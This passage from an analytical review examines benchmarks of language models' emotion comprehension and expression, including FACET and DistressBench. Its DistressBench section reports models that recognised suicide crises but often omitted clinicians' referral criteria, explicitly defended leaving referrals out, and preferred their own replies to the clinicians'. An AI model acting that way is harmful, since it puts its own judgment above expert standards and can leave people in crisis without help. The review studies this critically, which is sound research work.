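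The better models showed no advantage for English texts here either. Two of the tweet collections have English and Spanish versions, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.79 and 0.78 on the English ones and 0.80 and 0.84 on the Spanish ones. The tweets differ between the two versions, so this doesn't show that the model understands Spanish better. All five languages are also widely used in Europe. In BRIGHTER, by contrast, the best model's score halved when the texts were translated from Portuguese into Emakhuwa.

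Translating the emotion words can also lower a model's score unfairly. Spanish speakers use *vergüenza* for both shame and embarrassment, so a translated list containing both emotions could offer the same word twice, and a model could lose marks for a distinction the Spanish list doesn't make. Piccolo and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only four broad emotions, so their results can't show how serious it is for a list of 27.

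Even in one language, datasets use the same word differently. On English GoEmotions comments, Jev labelled 306 of 2,034 "joy" comments as anger and 169 as sadness. The joy category followed GoEmotions' own scheme for merging positive emotions, so it also included emotions such as admiration and approval. Someone who writes "you're right, that was a disgraceful decision" approves of a comment but hardly sounds joyful. A small model trained on GoEmotions made far fewer of these errors, probably because it had learned how the dataset uses the word. Translation adds another set of conventions.

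### What to report

Li recommends reporting performance across plausible versions of a prompt, and Gunes and colleagues recommend documenting the trial and error that led to the final one. A report on an emotion benchmark should include:

- the exact prompt, including any system prompt, the order and definitions of the labels, and the examples
- every version the researchers tried, and whether they chose the final one by checking which scored best
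- the average and spread of scores across several versions, with repeated runs of the same version to show how much is luck
- the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't use
- for expression, whether the prompt asked for a particular emotion or left the model to its default tone
- for other languages, the language of the instructions and labels, and whether native speakers checked the translation

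Variation between prompts matters most when models have similar scores. Jev and GPT-6 Luna differ by only 0.1 points on average, but each varies by about a point between prompts, so either could come first in a test with a single prompt.

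## Testing comprehension and expression in the same models

A multiple-choice test of emotion comprehension is cheap to run and easy to score, while a test of expression needs human readers or a judge model. If models that read emotion well also expressed it well, developers could skip the expression test. Most studies can't show whether the two skills go together because they test one skill at a time, usually in different models. Three studies from 2026 come closer to answering this question.

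### Taking the emotion out and putting it back

In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) tested five models on both comprehension and expression with the same texts. The texts came from UniC, a collection of clips of about ten seconds from YouTube monologues such as book and film reviews. Jafari and colleagues used only the transcripts, each labelled as disappointment, disgust, confusion, contentment, joy, surprise or neutral.

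1. The model rewrote a transcript to remove its emotional expressions, changing as little as possible.
2. It put the original emotion back in, again with few changes and without naming the emotion.
3. Five people read the result and each chose the emotion they perceived from the same seven labels. The most common choice became the reference answer.
4. The model also labelled the original transcript and its own rewritten version.

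In one transcript, a reviewer recommends a novel whose heroine kills and eats her ex-lovers. The dataset's label is contentment, because the reviewer enjoyed the book. GPT-4.1 removed the recommendation, then expressed contentment again by calling the book "fascinating" and "strangely satisfying". Two of the five readers chose contentment, and the other three chose joy, surprise and neutral.

The researchers calculated four scores from 277 transcripts per model. The last column shows GPT-4.1's macro F1.

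| Score | What it compares | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original | The model's label for the original, and the dataset's label | 0.49 |
| Reading generated text | The model's label for its rewritten text, and the readers' label | 0.74 |
| Generation | The emotion requested, and the readers' label | 0.72 |
| Self-consistency | The emotion requested, and the model's label for its own text | 0.77 |

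Readers perceived the requested emotion in 74% of GPT-4.1's texts. The rate was highest for disappointment (88%) and lowest for contentment (47%). The published rates imply that readers saw contentment in only 38 texts, although GPT-4.1 was asked to express it in 68. Readers perceived many of the others as joyful or neutral.

Another example shows why a model shouldn't grade its own writing. A reviewer said they preferred light-hearted stories, and GPT-4.1 added that such stories bring "a gentle smile or a comforting warmth". All five readers labelled the text neutral, but GPT-4.1 labelled it contentment, so it got credit for self-consistency but not for generation.

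All five models scored higher at generation than at reading the original transcripts, so the scores don't support Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that generation is the more challenging skill. But the generation task was easier than it looks. In a sample of 84 supposedly neutral texts from each model, readers still perceived an emotion in 30 of GPT-4.1's and 8 of Llama 3.3 70B's. If that emotion was the one the model then had to add, the model got credit for emotion that came from the YouTuber. And 66 of the 277 transcripts were neutral to begin with, so for those the model did best by leaving the text unchanged.

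### Partial credit and the 73% correlation

Macro F1 treats joy in place of contentment as no better than joy in place of disgust. To give credit for near misses, Jafari and colleagues used an emotion cost matrix, a table with a penalty for each possible mix-up. They first set the penalties by hand, with lower ones for confusing two pleasant or two unpleasant emotions. They then calculated a second matrix with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a program that learns to represent data with a few numbers. It gave each emotion word three coordinates, and the penalty for confusing two emotions was:

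cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between them

The researchers rescaled the costs to run from 0 to 1. A model's score is effectively 1 minus its average cost.

This scoring was very generous. GPT-4.1 missed the requested emotion in 72 texts, but judging by its score, the average miss still received about 86% of full marks. Across the five models, generation scores rose from 0.60–0.72 to 0.93–0.96, which left a much smaller gap between the best and worst models.

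| Model | Reading the original, macro F1 | Generation, macro F1 | Reading the original, partial credit | Generation, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

With the VAE's costs, the two reading scores and self-consistency averaged a 95% correlation with one another, while generation averaged a 73% correlation with those three. Jafari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that comprehension scores can't replace a test of generation.

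The size of the gap depends on the scoring. The table shows the same correlations under all three methods, calculated from the published scores.

| Scoring method | Reading and self-consistency with one another | Generation with those three |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Costs set by hand | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Costs from the VAE | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The bigger problem is that there are only five models. With so few, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.98, so the true relationship could plausibly be anything from moderately negative to almost perfectly positive. The result also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which was the worst at reading the originals but third at generation. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.90.

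Some difference between the two columns was also to be expected. The two reading scores and the self-consistency score all depend on the labels the model chooses, so they partly measure its skill at labelling, while the generation score does not.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B were clearly ahead of the others at both reading the originals and generating text. The two skills therefore seem related, though the weaker models' results suggest that the relationship is imperfect.

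### FACET: accurate readers with unpopular replies

FACET, a May 2026 benchmark by Lv and colleagues, suggests a much wider gap. It has 480 items in both Chinese and English. Psychologists designed templates, language models drafted candidate items, and the psychologists revised and filtered the drafts.

Of these items, 300 have fixed answers and are scored by accuracy, the share a model gets right. They cover five tasks with 60 items each: naming stated emotions, naming hidden emotions, predicting how someone will feel, choosing a socially suitable response, and rating the severity of a suicide risk. The rest test interaction. The model replies to a message from someone who is upset, and a judge compares its reply with another model's. Each model gets an Elo rating from these comparisons.

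| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Interaction rating, Chinese | Interaction rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 57% | 1088 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 54% | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 53% | 994 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 47% | 975 | 1089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 44% | 1054 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 50% | 1252 | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 47% | 1214 | 1263 |
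| Qwen3 235B | 47% | 40% | 996 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47% | 44% | 997 | 1150 |

GPT-5 ranked second in accuracy in both languages, but ninth in interaction in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 ranked seventh in accuracy in Chinese and sixth in English, but second and first in interaction. When the judge compared the two models' English replies and picked a winner, it chose GPT-5 only 1.4% of the time.

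Across all nine models, the correlation between accuracy and interaction is −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. These figures are also uncertain because the sample is so small. A true correlation of 0.6 could just barely produce the English result by chance.

No model did well on hidden emotions in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 38.33%. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The reference answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance", mistaking polite resistance for hurt.

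GPT-5 had the best score on the Chinese version of the task, 57.6%. Lv and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back, but had chosen the 62 emotion labels partly for their relevance to Chinese. An English speaker may find it harder to choose between "aversion", "dissatisfaction" and "resentment", so the drop in English may not be entirely due to worse comprehension.

### Who compared the replies?

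Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies and was also one of the nine models tested. Its scoring doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies much, since they ranked third in Chinese and seventh in English.

To choose a judge, Lv and colleagues compared seven models with three psychological experts on 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more overall, with a kappa of 0.67 against Gemini's 0.64. The researchers chose Gemini because its agreement varied less across the five qualities to be judged and because it was better at recognising formulaic replies. They also instructed it to mark down stock phrases and long replies.

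These are sensible preferences for emotional support, but they affect what the rating means. GPT-5's English ratings for the five qualities differ enormously.

| Quality | What the judge looked for | GPT-5's rating | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion regulation | Practical coping strategies that fit the situation | 1474 | 2nd |
| Emotion deepening | Questions that help the person explore a feeling | 1116 | 5th |
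| Empathetic understanding | A personal response that validates the feeling | 801 | 8th |
| Emotion matching | A tone that suits the person's mood | 653 | 9th |
| Expression naturalness | Wording like everyday speech | 604 | 9th |

GPT-5 was good at helping someone cope but lost badly on tone and wording. In a Chinese example, a woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently remembered a colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao pointed out how much that contrast must have hurt. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

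Gemini agreed with the experts least about naturalness (0.57), so GPT-5's very low naturalness rating deserves some caution. But GPT-5 also came last in emotion matching, where Gemini and the experts agreed well (0.77), so noise in Gemini's ratings probably can't explain the whole result.

Lv and colleagues suggest that preference training is responsible. In their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that sound safe and sympathetic, so models learn set phrases instead of responding to the particular person. They didn't test this by comparing models before and after this training. Kimi K2 and Doubao presumably had some preference training too, so it can't alone explain why their replies did so much better than GPT-5's. The study found that one judge, following these instructions, preferred other models' replies.

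### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

The third study, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), covers conversations in which a poor reply could be dangerous. It tested 25 models on 718 simulated English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation has its own checklist, averaging about ten criteria, and three judge models decide by majority whether the final reply meets each one.

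| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the person to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The best-known finding is that models often recognised a crisis without taking the right action. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' criteria for directing the person to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article about the research, says in its summary that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

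The models usually offered some help even in the third of cases where they missed a criterion. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model had suggested some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in 5.5%, which works out at about 2% of all recognised crises. More often, the model missed the criterion because its advice was incomplete or too general, or because it had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply.

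Even 2% is worrying when someone may be in danger. But the 35.3% figure measures how fully the models followed the clinicians' plans, not how often they left people without a referral.

DistressBench also doesn't test comprehension separately. The judges check the same reply for both recognition and action, so a model that understood the crisis but didn't make this clear would fail on recognition. Clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition implicitly.

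Even so, models that recognise crises more often may also act on them more reliably. The highest-scoring model fully recognised the crisis in 1,786 of a possible 2,139 replies and missed an action in 15.9% of those. The lowest-scoring model fully recognised it in 322 and missed an action in 69.6% of those. This comparison covers only the two extremes.

### Could the models have done better?

Rein and colleagues ran another experiment to find out why the models missed criteria. They showed 22 of the models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. Without seeing the criterion, the model chose the better message to send. In a separate condition, it saw the criterion and identified which reply met it.

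When the researchers weighted the failures by importance, 85% of the total came from cases where the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't consider it the better message. Only 4% came from cases where it couldn't tell the two replies apart. When models explained their choices about directing people to help, they explicitly defended leaving this out 39% of the time.

This suggests that the models often disagree with the clinicians' standards rather than fail to understand them. The 85% is probably too high, though, because models also tend to prefer their own replies to the clinicians' reference replies. They chose another model's reply over their own 34% of the time, but chose the clinicians' reply only 10% of the time. Models that can recognise a good reply also can't always write one. After describing what its reply lacked, a model met the criterion only 53% of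 the time.

The safety disclaimers are an even clearer case of a difference in style. Of the 25 models, 22 included the required disclaimer between 5% and 11% of the time, while one did so 85% of the time. It seems unlikely that only one developer has built a model capable of writing a disclaimer. (The prompt for drafting the checklists also required a disclaimer criterion in every conversation, so its presence doesn't show that clinicians considered it essential each time.)

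Models seem to be improving at the obvious cases. Transluce's *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled when suicide came up in creative writing or role-play.

### Separate abilities or different tests?

One interpretation of these studies is that understanding an emotion and expressing one are separate abilities, so a model can have one without the other. Another is that the abilities are closely related, but the tests are noisy and reward different styles.

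Noise alone can make a strong relationship look weak. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is 1 for a test with no random error and 0 for a test whose scores are entirely random error. If the true correlation between comprehension and expression is 0.9 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.9 × √0.48, or about 0.62. Random error is a serious concern in the study by Jafari and colleagues because the generation scores are close together. With 277 texts, each model's share of successful texts has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

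Style matters more in the other two studies. The highest-scoring model on DistressBench wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. Longer replies tended to meet more criteria, and a simple adjustment for length moved this model from first to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because it takes words to give a crisis line or a safety plan. FACET's judge, by contrast, was instructed to penalise English replies of more than 300 words, and severely penalise those over 480, so writing at such length would have lowered the model's score there.

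Not all readers share the FACET judges' dislike of stock phrases, either. Readers in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found models' formulaic replies more empathic than human ones, so GPT-5's replies might have ranked higher if ordinary readers had judged them.

Some evidence suggests that comprehension and expression are separate abilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recurring finding that models are better at the cognitive side of empathy, identifying what someone feels, than at the affective side, which includes warmth and concern. It also warns that readers tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic regardless of content.

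Bollepally and colleagues looked for a gap between comprehension and expression in a single model, Llama 3.2 3B. A simple program that used the model's internal activations identified which of ten emotions a text expressed 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a program that used only the words, so the activations contained some information about the emotion beyond the vocabulary. The emotion was weaker in the model's replies, particularly to angry users, but a calm reply may suit its role as a medical assistant.

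*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* points to the same explanation. With their default instructions, the two models in that study rarely expressed anger, and almost always did so in reply to an angry message. They could apparently tell when anger was relevant but usually didn't express it.

Differences in style and standards probably explain much of the gap in FACET and DistressBench, and the study by Jafari and colleagues is too small to show that comprehension and expression are separate abilities. But a developer still shouldn't use a comprehension score to predict how a chatbot will reply. Even if a model is able to write a warm reply, it may still send a list of solutions to someone whose anniversary was ruined, and that person gets the same reply they would get from a model without the ability.

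A better experiment would use the same messages to test both skills. The model would identify what the person feels and why, then reply to the same message in a separate conversation. If its bad replies were mostly to messages it had misread, comprehension would be the likely cause. If they were just as common for messages it had read correctly, the researchers could ask for a short reply in the voice of a close friend and have the judge compare the models again. If GPT-5 then rated close to Kimi K2, its low rating in FACET would be mostly due to its default style.
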